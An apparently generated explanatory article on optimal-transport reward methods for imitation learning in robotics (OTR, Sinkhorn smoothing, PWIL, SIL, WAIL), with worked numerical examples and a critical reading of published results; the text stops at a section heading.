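# Optimal-transport rewards from demonstrations: how they are computed, what they assume and where they fail

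## Rewards from demonstrations and the basics of optimal transport

An optimal-transport reward measures how closely a robot or simulated agent has matched an expert's recorded behaviour. Engineers train agents on it when they have a few recordings of a task done well but no reliable formula for success. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics about moving one pile of material into the shape of another at the least total cost. Here the piles are the situations the agent encountered and those the expert encountered. The lower the cost of moving one onto the other, the higher the agent's reward.

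### A robot picks up a block

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. For example, Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a block. Their state, the list of numbers that describes the situation at one moment, contains the gripper's position and orientation, its finger joints' positions and velocities, and the block's position and orientation. An action is seven numbers that specify a small change in the gripper's pose and a command to the fingers.

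A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps a state to an action or to probabilities over actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states an agent passes through when it follows a policy from start to finish. A demonstration is a trajectory recorded from an expert, and the learner is the agent that has to imitate it.

The task reward is the true measure of success, for example 1 when the block reaches the target height and 0 otherwise. Training aims to maximize the return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Nouri and colleagues use γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one.

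### Why not just write the reward?

The obvious reward, 1 for success and 0 for everything else, gives an untrained robot arm almost nothing to learn from, because the arm almost never lifts a block by accident. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tested this reward on a simulated arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm never learned the full task when attempts started with both bricks on the table. It did learn when they started attempts partway along successful trajectories, which already amounts to borrowing from a demonstration.

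The usual remedy is to reward the steps along the way. Popov and colleagues gave 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for grasping it and 1 for stacking it, with smoother terms for distance. This eventually worked, but in an earlier version the arm flipped the brick over because the grasping term used the wrong reference point on it. In another version the arm did not stack the brick at all, because letting go meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Nine years later, Nouri and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded the height of the block. The arm hovered partway up, collecting reward at every step without finishing the task. They fixed this by rewarding only new height.

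Language models now write and revise reward code as well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of such systems, reports that their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones. This saves labour but does less to ensure that a high score reflects the behaviour the designer intended. On a benchmark of simulated humanoids, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75% on the benchmark's own rewards for walking and crawling, but two raters, both of them authors, judged all nine unnatural. Two raters is a small panel. Still, a scripted humanoid that hopped along facing backwards earned a comparable score, although it was clearly not walking.

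Showing a task is often easier than specifying it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

### Three uses for a demonstration

The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is to copy the actions. Behaviour cloning treats a demonstration as a set of states paired with the expert's actions, and fits a policy that gives those actions high probability in those states. Its weakness is that small mistakes can lead to larger ones. If a robot arm drifts slightly, it can reach a state that no demonstration contains, act badly there and drift further. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes these compounding errors and the standard fix, which is to run the policy, ask the expert what to do in the states it reached, and retrain. The expert must therefore be available during training.

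*Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) shows how severe the drift can be. The researchers cloned one human demonstration for each of 14 tasks on a real robot arm and tested each policy from 20 starting conditions. The average success rate was 36.1%. This is a harsh test because one demonstration covers only one starting condition. Cloning does much better with enough varied data, and *Physical AI* notes that policies learned from human recordings have solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not. Cloning also needs the expert's actions, which a video of a person doesn't contain.

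Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the reward function that the expert was maximising, then trains a policy on it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) identified the central difficulty that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any expert, because it makes every policy optimal.

Stronger assumptions narrow the set of rewards that could explain the demonstrations. If the expert chooses at random but favours better actions in a precisely known way, and the environment's dynamics and discount factor are also known, the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to a "potential", as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out. This means that adding γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, leaves the behaviour unchanged. In the discounted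 sum of rewards, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(first state), which no action can alter. Demonstrations under a second, sufficiently different set of dynamics can remove this ambiguity, according to work that *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on. Removing it gives a reward that still applies when the circumstances change.

The remaining option is to skip the expert's reasons and score closeness. States near the demonstration get a high score and states far from it a low one. Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, call this reward assignment and write the general form as

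r̂(sᵢ) = − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ c(sᵢ, eⱼ)

where sᵢ is a learner state, the eⱼ are the expert's states, c is a distance between states, and the weights wᵢⱼ settle which expert states count for which learner state. Transport methods take the weights from a transport plan.

Transport methods mostly score how closely the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, without modelling why the expert acted. Haldar and colleagues nonetheless class their transport score as inverse reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues say only that the setting is "closely related" to it, which seems the better description. Suppose the expert swung the arm wide to avoid a mug on the way to the block, and someone then takes the mug away. The closeness score still favours the wide swing, while a reward for lifting the block would not. The score is therefore a proxy for the task reward. The exceptions are some methods that train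 a scoring network against the learner as it improves, which descend more directly from inverse reinforcement learning.

### Imitation as matching two distributions

Why should closeness to the expert's states produce success at the task? The argument goes through the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

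For the block-lifting arm, this is the discounted share of time it spends taking each action in each situation. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) calls it the policy's statistical "footprint". The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

A policy's expected return equals the average task reward under its occupancy measure ρ, divided by 1 − γ. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same expected return under every reward function of states and actions. So a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly does as well as the expert, even if the task reward is unknown.

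Inverse reinforcement learning can also be reduced to matching the expert's occupancy measure. One standard version searches for a cost function under which the expert has a lower cost than any other policy, then trains the learner to minimise that cost. Zhu and colleagues, following Ho and Ermon, show that the cost function can be eliminated, which leaves the single problem of choosing a policy that keeps some randomness in its actions and makes the discrepancy between its occupancy measure and the expert's small. This leaves open how to measure the discrepancy.

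In practice nobody has the full occupancy measures, so transport methods usually replace them with recorded trajectories, giving each of the T states in a trajectory a weight of 1/T. This drops the discounting, the order of the states, and often the actions.

### When the learner and the expert visit different states

The standard discrepancies compare two distributions μ and ν point by point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages log(μ/ν) under μ. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence forms the equal mixture of μ and ν and averages the KL divergence of each from that mixture. Both work well when the distributions overlap, but early in training the learner's and expert's distributions may hardly overlap, because an unskilled learner spends its time in states the expert never visited.

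The extreme case is two point masses. Put all of the learner's mass at a state x and all of the expert's at a different state y:

- KL is infinite, since the expert's distribution has no mass at x and the ratio divides by zero.
- JS is log 2, about 0.69. The mixture has mass ½ at each point, so each of the two KL terms is log(1/½).
- The Wasserstein distance, the transport measure defined below, is simply the distance from x to y.

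*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) works through the case x = 0, y = 10, where the Wasserstein distance is 10. If x is the learner's state and y is the expert's, moving the learner to 9 reduces the Wasserstein distance to 1, while KL remains infinite and JS remains log 2. Neither changes until the learner lands exactly on the expert's state, so neither rewards the learner for getting closer.

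*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) made this argument for image generators, using two parallel lines instead of two points. The argument also applies to adversarial imitation, a popular family of methods that trains a classifier to separate learner states from expert states and rewards the learner when its states are hard to tell from the expert's. With an ideal classifier, the most common version minimises JS. When the two sets of states don't overlap, that classifier gives every learner state zero probability of coming from the expert, so a gripper 10 cm from the block gets the same minimum score as one 1 cm away. *Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) gives the same reason for using transport to teach simulated characters to move.

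How much this matters in practice is less clear than the two-point example suggests. Real classifiers are not ideal, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that image generators usually train on a modified objective that gives stronger gradients when the classifier is confident. In *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020) compared a transport reward with a strong adversarial method on six simulated movement tasks. Transport did better on four, equally well on one and worse on one. But the adversarial method needed less practice in the environment on three of the six, which would be surprising if its signal vanished whenever the learner was far from the expert. Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues add that the adversarial method needed careful tuning to perform this well. The non-overlap argument is a good reason to try transport, but it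 doesn't settle which method will do better on a given task.

### Optimal transport between two lists of states

Take a learner trajectory with states s₁, …, s_T and a demonstration with states e₁, …, e_N. The ground cost c(sᵢ, eⱼ) is the chosen distance between one learner state and one expert state. A transport plan is a table of non-negative numbers Pᵢⱼ, where Pᵢⱼ says how much of learner state i goes to expert state j. The table has to satisfy two constraints:

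- each row adds up to 1/T, so that all of every learner state goes somewhere;
- each column adds up to 1/N, so that every expert state receives its full share.

Dadashi and colleagues compare optimal transport to moving earth. The learner's states are piles of dirt, the expert's states are holes, and the transport plan determines which dirt goes into which hole. A pile can be split between holes. With five learner states and four expert states, each pile has size 0.20 and each hole has size 0.25, so a one-to-one assignment is impossible.

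The optimal plan is the table that minimises the total cost Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ c(sᵢ, eⱼ). Finding it exactly is a linear programming problem, but most reward methods use a faster approximation, Sinkhorn's algorithm. When the ground cost is a true distance (symmetric, zero only between identical states, never longer than a detour through a third state), the minimum is the Wasserstein distance. Papers often use the term more loosely. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024) and *Align Your Intents* (2024) both use it for a general cost function. Zhu and colleagues reserve it for costs built from a true distance. The distinction matters whenever an argument relies on the properties of a true distance.

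A small example shows the constraints at work. Let states be positions on a line, with the expert at 0 and 2 and the learner at 0 and 1. Each state carries mass ½, and the cost is the distance between positions. The cheapest plan is:

| | Expert at 0 | Expert at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner at 0 | cost 0, mass ½ | cost 2, mass 0 |
| Learner at 1 | cost 1, mass 0 | cost 1, mass ½ |

The total is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½, so the Wasserstein distance is ½. The crossed plan, which sends 0 to 2 and 1 to 0, has a larger total of ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1½. Splitting the optimal plan's total by row suggests a reward, with no penalty for the learner being at 0 and a penalty of ½ for being at 1.

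Now suppose the learner stays at 0 for both steps. Each of its states coincides with an expert state, so a rule that only matched each state to its nearest expert state would give it a perfect score. Optimal transport penalizes staying at the start of the demonstration because the column constraint still requires half the mass to go to position 2. That half travels a distance of 2, which raises the total to 1.

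### What a small transport cost guarantees

An exact match of occupancy measures guarantees the expert's return. A near match guarantees an average task reward close to the expert's if the reward depends only on the state and changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving a bit of mass over a distance c then changes its reward by at most L × c. Summed over the whole plan, these changes make the learner's average task reward per step differ from the expert's by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. In the example on the line, if the task reward equals the position, then L = 1. The expert averages 1 and the learner averages ½, so the gap is ½, which equals the Wasserstein distance.

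A transport reward therefore depends first on whether the distance between states is meaningful for the task. Dadashi and colleagues remark that defining such a distance "is non trivial". With the block, a few millimetres can separate a firm grip from a miss, which makes L so large that the guarantee is useless. A learner that copies the whole arm motion but closes its fingers just beside the block may differ from the expert only slightly in the gripper's coordinates, with a larger difference only in the block's. If the block's coordinates are a few entries in a long list, the transport cost stays low even though the task fails.

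Plain optimal transport ignores the order in which states are visited. If the learner on the line visits 1 before 0, the table and the cost of ½ stay the same. Similarly, if the states don't include velocities, a robot that carries the block from the target back to its starting place passes through the same states as one that delivers it, so both get the same score.

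## Computing a transport reward step by step

The Wasserstein distance gives one number for a whole trajectory, but reinforcement learning needs a reward at every step. Splitting the transport plan's total cost by learner state provides these rewards. *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a simple method called Optimal Transport Reward labeling (OTR). It is for offline learning, in which an agent trains only on a fixed set of recorded trajectories. OTR compares each unlabelled trajectory with a demonstration and attaches a reward to every state. Any offline learning algorithm can then train on the labelled trajectories.

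### The recipe

Suppose the expert visits positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the learner visits 0, 1 and 1.5. The ground cost is the distance between positions.

1. Build the cost matrix, with one row for each of the T learner states and one column for each of the N expert states. Here it is 3 × 3.
2. Give every learner state the weight 1/T and every expert state the weight 1/N. Here all the weights are ⅓.
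3. Find the cheapest transport plan P with those row and column totals.
4. Read off each state's reward, r(sᵢ) = − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ c(sᵢ, eⱼ).
5. Rescale the rewards to a range that suits the learning algorithm.

| | Expert at 0 | Expert at 1 | Expert at 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner at 0 | cost 0, mass ⅓ | cost 1 | cost 2 | 0 |
| Learner at 1 | cost 1 | cost 0, mass ⅓ | cost 1 | 0 |
| Learner at 1.5 | cost 1.5 | cost 0.5 | cost 0.5, mass ⅓ | −⅙ |

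The learner's last state is equally close to the expert's states 1 and 2, but the learner's visit to 1 is already matched to all the mass at the expert's 1, so the last state's mass goes to 2. The rewards add up to −⅙, the negative of the Wasserstein distance.

For the rescaling, Luo and colleagues borrow an exponential "squashing" function from earlier work. On their locomotion tasks it is

s(r) = 5 exp(5 T r / |A|)

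where |A| is the number of dimensions in an action. The factor T cancels the weight 1/T inside each reward, so that long trajectories don't get tiny rewards. The exponential then keeps every reward between 0 and 5, which helps because many offline algorithms are sensitive to scale. They finally multiply by 1000 and divide by the gap between the highest and lowest return in the dataset.

With a one-dimensional action, the example's rewards of 0, 0 and −⅙ become 5, 5 and 0.41. A learner that visits ⅙, 1⅙ and 1⅚ misses each expert state by ⅙ and has the same transport cost as the example, ⅙. But its squashed rewards add up to only 6.5, against 10.4 for the learner that gets two states exactly right and misses the third. Maximising squashed rewards is therefore not quite the same as minimising the Wasserstein distance, because at equal transport cost it favours a few large errors over many small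 ones.

The constants also matter somewhat. When Luo and colleagues replaced both 5s with 1s, their average score across nine datasets fell from 77.1 to 71.8. Scores fell on all nine, although many of the individual drops are within the noise. Luo and colleagues concluded that OTR is "not sensitive" to the choice.

### A state's reward depends on the whole trajectory

If the learner instead visits 1, 1 and 1.5, the expert's state at 0 must still receive its ⅓ of mass, and the lowest-cost source is one of the visits to 1. The total cost rises to ½. The state 1.5 still accounts for ⅙, and the two visits to 1 share the other ⅓.

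Every way of splitting the ⅓ penalty between the two visits to 1 is equally optimal, so an exact solver may assign it all to one visit or divide it in any other way. The smoothed solvers described below treat identical states identically, so each visit gets −⅙. The same state earned 0 in the trajectory 0, 1, 1.5. The penalty arises here because the learner never visits 0, and the plan assigns it to the states matched to 0, even though being at position 1 is no worse than before.

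Papagiannis and Li (2020) warn in *Imitation learning with Sinkhorn Distances* that the same state and action can get "significantly different rewards" in different trajectories, which can make the objective hard to optimise. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. The transport reward breaks that assumption, and the effect on training depends on the algorithm.

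The reward can be computed only after the trajectory is over. This is not a problem for OTR, because its recordings are already complete, but an agent that learns while acting has to wait until the end of each attempt to get its rewards.

### How well OTR worked

Luo and colleagues tested OTR on D4RL, a public collection of recorded trajectories for offline learning. The main test used nine datasets of varying quality from three simulated bodies (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running cheetah). They replaced the original rewards with OTR rewards, computed using cosine distance between states, and trained policies with Implicit Q-Learning, a widely used offline algorithm. They ran each experiment with ten random seeds. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

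With one demonstration, OTR averaged 76.2, while the same algorithm with the true rewards averaged 76.9. A method that uses the output of a network trained to tell expert states from others as the reward averaged 65.4, and plain behaviour cloning averaged 51.9. With several demonstrations, OTR solves a separate transport problem for each and uses the rewards from the one that gives the trajectory the highest return. With ten demonstrations, it averaged 77.1.

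OTR and the true rewards differed widely on some datasets despite their similar averages. OTR scored 78.7 against 66.2 for the true rewards on one hopper dataset, but 66.0 against 73.8 on one walker dataset. With a second offline algorithm, OTR averaged 73.0 and the true rewards 76.9, a wider gap than in the headline result. Cloning only the best tenth of the trajectories, selected by true reward, averaged 74.0, so much of the benefit on these datasets comes from picking out the good trajectories.

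The demonstrations were also about as favourable as possible. The researchers chose the trajectory with the highest true return from each dataset, so each demonstration came from the same body and simulator as the data. They did this to make evaluation easier and note that in practice someone would supply demonstrations separately.

On eight datasets for a simulated hand, OTR's total score of 122 was slightly higher than the 118 from true rewards. But two pen-turning datasets account for 114 of OTR's points. On the other six, which involve opening a door, using a hammer and moving a ball, neither reward produced a score above 6, so OTR matches the true reward there mostly because both do badly. The result on six maze datasets is more convincing, with totals of 384 for OTR and 378 for the true rewards.

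OTR needs little compute. It labelled a million transitions in about a minute on one consumer graphics card, compared with about 20 minutes for training the policy.

### Entropic regularisation and Sinkhorn's algorithm

Zhu and colleagues estimate that finding the exact optimal plan for two trajectories of N states takes around N³ log N operations. For 1,000 states, that is several billion operations per trajectory, and a dataset may contain a thousand trajectories.

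Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, proposed solving a slightly different problem. Instead of minimising the transport cost alone, minimise

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ − ε H(P), where H(P) = − Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

H is the entropy of the plan, which is high when the plan spreads mass over many pairs of states and low when it concentrates mass on a few. Using H to favour spread-out plans is called entropic regularisation, and the number ε sets how strongly to favour them. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes ε as a temperature and shows that the regularised problem always has exactly one solution, even when several plans are equally good in the original problem.

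The solution has a convenient form, which *Optimal transport problems regularized by generic convex functions* (2020) writes as

Pᵢⱼ = uᵢ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, with Kᵢⱼ = exp(−cᵢⱼ / ε)

The matrix K is known from the start. It has large entries for cheap pairs and small entries for expensive ones. The only unknowns are one multiplier uᵢ for each row and one multiplier vⱼ for each column, and these have to give the plan the right totals. Sinkhorn's algorithm starts with every vⱼ equal to 1 and alternates two updates:

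- uᵢ ← (1/T) / Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ vⱼ, which corrects the row totals;
- vⱼ ← (1/N) / Σᵢ Kᵢⱼ uᵢ, which corrects the column totals.

Each update disturbs the sums that the previous one corrected, but by less each time. For the trajectory 0, 1, 1.5 with ε = 0.5, the first row update makes every row sum to 0.33, but the columns sum to 0.35, 0.46 and 0.20. The column update corrects the column sums but changes the row sums to 0.32, 0.29 and 0.40. After about a dozen rounds, all the row and column sums are close to 0.33. The rewards are then −0.06, −0.12 and −0.18, whereas the exact plan gave 0, 0 and −0.17. States 0 and 1 now get negative rewards even though they match expert states, because the smoothed plan sends some of their mass to other expert states.

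Each round processes every entry of the matrix once or twice, so it takes on the order of N² operations. *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration* (2017) proved that the method approximates the true transport cost in time nearly proportional to the size of the cost matrix. In the bound that Zhu and colleagues quote, halving the permitted error quadruples the running time, and ε has to shrink along with the error. The guarantee doesn't cover runs that keep ε fixed and stop after a convenient number of rounds.

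Cuturi reported that Sinkhorn's algorithm ran several orders of magnitude faster than the exact solvers of the time. By a rough count of operations the advantage is smaller, since for 1,000 states several thousand rounds take as many operations as one exact solution. But Sinkhorn's updates are plain matrix arithmetic, which graphics chips do very fast and for many trajectories at once. Luo and colleagues got their one-minute labelling time this way.

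### Too much smoothing rewards standing still

*Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) shows that as ε shrinks towards zero, the plan approaches the most spread-out of the minimum-cost plans. This is why two identical visits to position 1 split their penalty evenly. It also shows that as ε grows, the plan approaches one that ignores costs and matches every learner state equally with every expert state.

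At that extreme, each entry of the 3 × 3 plan is 1/9, and a state's penalty is its average distance to all the expert's states, divided by 3. A learner that copies the expert, visiting 0, 1 and 2, has a total cost of (3 + 2 + 3)/9 = 0.889. A learner that stays at 1 throughout has a lower total cost, (2 + 2 + 2)/9 = 0.667, because position 1 is in the middle of the expert's states.

Intermediate values of ε show how the problem develops. The costs below are Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ for the smoothed plan, without the entropy term.

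| ε | Perfect imitation (0, 1, 2) | Sitting still (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| no limit | 0.89 | 0.67 |

The transport cost of sitting still is the same at every ε, because the learner's states are all identical and every way of matching them to the demonstration has the same cost. The order reverses at an ε of about 2.3, slightly more than the largest distance in the matrix.

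The right ε therefore depends on the units of the ground cost. Switching from metres to centimetres makes all the costs a hundred times larger, so ε has to increase by the same factor. Zhu and colleagues advise choosing ε on the scale of typical costs, for example the median over a representative sample. In the table the median cost is 1, and at ε = 1 perfect imitation has a cost of 0.42. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between imitating and sitting still shrinks by almost two thirds, so the median seems better as an upper limit for ε than as a target.

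Setting ε too low can cause numerical errors. With a cost of 2 and ε = 0.01, the entry of K is exp(−200), or about 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, and the algorithm may then divide by zero. The standard remedy is to do the updates on logarithms. Small values of ε also need more rounds.

Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues, in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport*, used ε = 0.05 with up to 20,000 rounds and tested other values on agents that learned by acting in simulators. Large values hurt performance and sufficiently small ones did about equally well, so the researchers suggest leaving ε at a small default. They also report that at very small ε, Sinkhorn's algorithm found plans with lower cost than an exact solver did. That is impossible if both plans satisfy the constraints, the exact solver has finished and the comparison leaves out the entropy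 term, so at least one of these conditions probably failed.

Luo and colleagues tested extreme smoothing by running OTR with the fully uniform plan, the limit in the last row of the table. The average score over the nine locomotion datasets fell only from 76.2 to 73.4. More than half of that loss came from a single hopper dataset, where the score dropped from 84.8 to 69.8. The uniform plan did slightly better on four of the datasets.

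This loss is surprisingly small for a reward that can rank sitting still above perfect imitation. One likely reason is that a good runner repeats the same few poses, so average distance to the expert's states separates running from falling over. A task that must move from a start to a different end, such as carrying a block to a shelf, is closer to the example on the line.

### Removing the bias

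With smoothing, even the transport cost from a trajectory to itself is above zero. The debiased Sinkhorn divergence subtracts these self-costs:

S(μ, ν) = W(μ, ν) − ½ W(μ, μ) − ½ W(ν, ν)

Here μ is the learner's distribution, ν is the expert's, and W is the minimum of the smoothed problem. For this formula, Zhu and colleagues define the smoothing term as ε times the KL divergence of the plan from the uniform matching. With fixed row and column totals, this term gives the same plan as the entropy term but sets the zero point so that the correction works.

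In the extreme case of the example, perfect imitation has a cost of 0.889 and both self-costs are also 0.889, so the divergence is 0. For the learner that sits at 1, the cost is 0.667, its own self-cost is 0 and the expert's is 0.889, so the divergence is 0.667 − 0.444 = 0.222, and perfect imitation again scores better.

The expert's self-cost is the same for every learner, so it can't affect the ranking. The learner's self-cost is larger when the learner's states are spread out, so subtracting it offsets the advantage that smoothing gives to states clustered in the middle and restores the order.

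Zhu and colleagues note that without the correction, the loss keeps pushing an agent that already matches its target, and that much existing work leaves the correction out. Omitting it probably does little harm when ε is small. It also keeps the method simpler, because the divergence requires solving a second transport problem, for the learner against itself, and choosing how to divide that self-cost among the states.

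### Greedy matching gives a reward at every step

An agent that learns while acting may need its reward before the attempt ends. Dadashi and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning (PWIL), the transport method that the previous section compared with an adversarial one. PWIL builds a transport plan one step at a time instead of solving for the optimal plan. Each time the agent reaches a new state, PWIL assigns that state's mass to the nearest expert states with remaining capacity, computes a reward that falls with the distance, and subtracts the capacity used. If the two trajectories are equally long, PWIL matches each new state to the nearest unused expert state.

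In the trajectory 1, 1, 1.5, PWIL matches the first visit to 1 with the expert's 1 at zero cost. That expert state then has no mass left to match, so the mass from the second visit has to go to 0 or 2, at a cost of ⅓ either way. If it goes to 0, the last state goes to 2 and the total cost is ½, the same as under the optimal plan. If it goes to 2, the last state has to go to 0 and the total is 0.83. Both choices have the same cost at the second step, and PWIL has to choose without information about later states.

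The greedy total is therefore at least as large as the true Wasserstein distance. Dadashi and colleagues give an example in which greedy matching totals 7 and optimal matching totals 5, but they found the gap to be small for the policies they trained. The reward still depends on the trajectory, but only up to the current step. The second visit to 1, for example, earns less than the first.

Their experiments measured distances over both states and actions, scaling each dimension by how much it varied in the demonstrations. They kept only one in 20 of the expert's steps on all but the shortest task, to make copying hard, and trained with ten random seeds. With a single thinned-out demonstration, the simulated humanoid scored above 7,000, which means it ran. Other work had treated a score of 5,000 as success, although a humanoid can get that by standing still.

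They also let expert states receive unlimited mass, which matched each learner state to its nearest expert state. Performance dropped significantly on three of the six tasks. So the column constraint, which forces the learner to cover the whole demonstration, matters when the agent generates its own behaviour. In offline learning, the agent can only choose among behaviours similar to those already in the data, which may partly explain why OTR worked without a proper transport plan.

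Whether greedy matching does worse than a Sinkhorn plan is less clear. Chang and colleagues swapped it into their own method and performance fell. Luo and colleagues ran PWIL offline with ten demonstrations and got mixed results:

- With actions included in the distance, PWIL beat OTR on seven of nine datasets. Its average was lower, 70.9 against 75.4, because of one bad result on a hopper dataset.
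- With states alone, PWIL scored close to zero on all nine.

They suggest that the choice of solver and cost function may explain the failure with states alone. The cost function or its scaling seems the more likely cause, since the same greedy rule worked well once actions were included.

### A learned cost makes the reward more discriminating

Sinkhorn Imitation Learning (SIL), from Papagiannis and Li, keeps the Sinkhorn plan but learns the ground cost. A neural network maps each state-action pair to a vector, and the cost is one minus the cosine of the angle between the learner's vector and the expert's. Training alternates between updating the network to maximize the transport cost between learner and expert and updating the policy to reduce it. The network thus learns features that still distinguish the learner from the expert.

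SIL's reward for the same trajectory changes as the network changes, and the method brings back the adversarial training that PWIL and OTR avoid. SIL also needs complete, new trajectories from the current policy, so it takes many environment steps to train. Papagiannis and Li allowed about 12.5 million steps on most tasks, compared with one million for PWIL.

The experiments covered five simulated bodies. With two demonstrations on the running cheetah, SIL scored 4,665, close to the expert's 4,726, while generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the best-known classifier-based method, scored 765. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored 5,184 and SIL 4,506. Overall, SIL was competitive but not clearly better. The reported SIL scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best from a search over six learning rates and three network output sizes.

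When a fixed cosine distance on raw states and actions replaced SIL's learned cost, the hopper's score fell from more than 3,300 to between 9 and 521, depending on the number of demonstrations. Papagiannis and Li concluded that the trained cost was crucial, but later work contradicts this as a general rule. Chang and colleagues got near-expert performance with a fixed distance between pairs of consecutive states and an algorithm that reuses old trajectories. Adding SIL's learned cost made their method perform worse. The low hopper scores probably came from combining that particular distance with SIL's training algorithm, rather than from a weakness of fixed costs in general.

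In one of the collapsed runs, the hopper trained on the fixed cost with two demonstrations ended at a transport distance of 0.036 from the expert, closer than the full method's 0.073, but scored 265 on the task against the full method's 3,377. The 0.036 may be a misprint, since the other two fixed-cost runs on the hopper ended at 0.55 and 0.78. If it is correct, the agent matched the demonstrations more closely than the full method did by this measure, while failing at the task.

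### A critic replaces the plan

The Wasserstein distance can also be defined without a transport plan. A function f of the state is called 1-Lipschitz if it changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The Wasserstein distance is the largest value, over all 1-Lipschitz functions, of f's average over the expert's states minus its average over the learner's.

For the learner at 0, 1 and 1.5, f(x) = x works. The average of f is 1 for the expert and ⅚ for the learner, a difference of ⅙. For the learner at 1, 1 and 1.5, f(x) = |x − 1| works. Its average is ⅔ for the expert and ⅙ for the learner, a difference of ½. Both differences equal the distances from the transport plans.

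*Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xiao, Ziesche and colleagues, 2019) uses f itself as the reward. Its method, WAIL, alternates between training a neural network (the critic) to make the difference in averages as large as possible and training the policy to collect high values of f. The reward is available immediately at any state, including unvisited ones, and for a fixed critic it doesn't depend on the rest of the trajectory.

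The reward depends on how recently the critic was updated. Position 1 is worth more than position 0 under f(x) = x, but less under f(x) = |x − 1|, because the learner has been spending too much time at position 1. f(x) = x also gives position 3 a higher reward than position 2, where the expert stopped. A policy that follows this reward for too long will overshoot, and only the next critic update can correct it.

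The other difficulty is keeping a neural network 1-Lipschitz. Whenever f(y) − f(x) exceeds the distance between a learner state x and an expert state y, WAIL subtracts the square of the excess, divided by 4ε, from the critic's objective. This penalty discourages steep functions but doesn't rule them out, so the result only approximates the Wasserstein distance.

Xiao and colleagues tested WAIL on nine simulated control tasks, with demonstrations of about 50 steps each. WAIL came close to the expert's performance on all nine with one demonstration, while GAIL needed more than 80 on a task in which a jointed arm reaches for a target. They also plotted the two learned rewards for the humanoid on a flat slice through its 393 dimensions of state and action. WAIL's reward sloped smoothly towards the expert's region, while GAIL's became nearly constant almost everywhere with 25 demonstrations. This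 fits the argument about non-overlapping distributions, although many points on the slice may correspond to situations far from the demonstrations.

It is less certain that WAIL succeeded because its critic measured transport distance accurately. Chang and colleagues cite research showing that such critics estimate the Wasserstein distance poorly. A smooth reward may help the policy even if it measures distance inaccurately.

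*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) still uses a critic. It measures distances in a space learned from a small set of random movements, so that closeness between states reflects how they lead to one another. The paper reports expert-level performance from one or a few demonstrations that contain no actions, and better results than earlier Wasserstein and adversarial methods on several simulated tasks.

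## Choosing the state representation and the distance

Every transport reward starts from a table of distances between learner states and expert states. Zhu and colleagues describe this ground cost as the main modelling choice in transport-based reinforcement learning, and they list a poor one among the main causes of misleading rewards. The methods rely on three assumptions about the states:

- The expert and the learner share a state space, so that each coordinate means the same thing for both.
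- The state contains everything that matters for success.
- A small distance between two states means a small difference for the task.

A shared state space does not work when a person demonstrates and a robot imitates, because a human hand has no gripper joints to compare. Gromov-Wasserstein matching avoids this problem by comparing distances within each trajectory. A shared state space can also fail when the demonstrator's and imitator's coordinates have the same names. Yang and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah on a demonstration from a cheetah with a torso half as long, and it scored 24 on a scale where 100 is expert level. The same method scored 90 with a demonstration from a normal cheetah.

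If the state leaves out something important, no choice of distance can make up for it. Suppose the state includes finger positions but not grip force. A firm grip and one that will slip a second later are then the same state, so the distance between them is zero.

The third assumption causes trouble most often, because it can fail even when expert and learner are the same robot with the same sensors.

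### Mixed units and long lists

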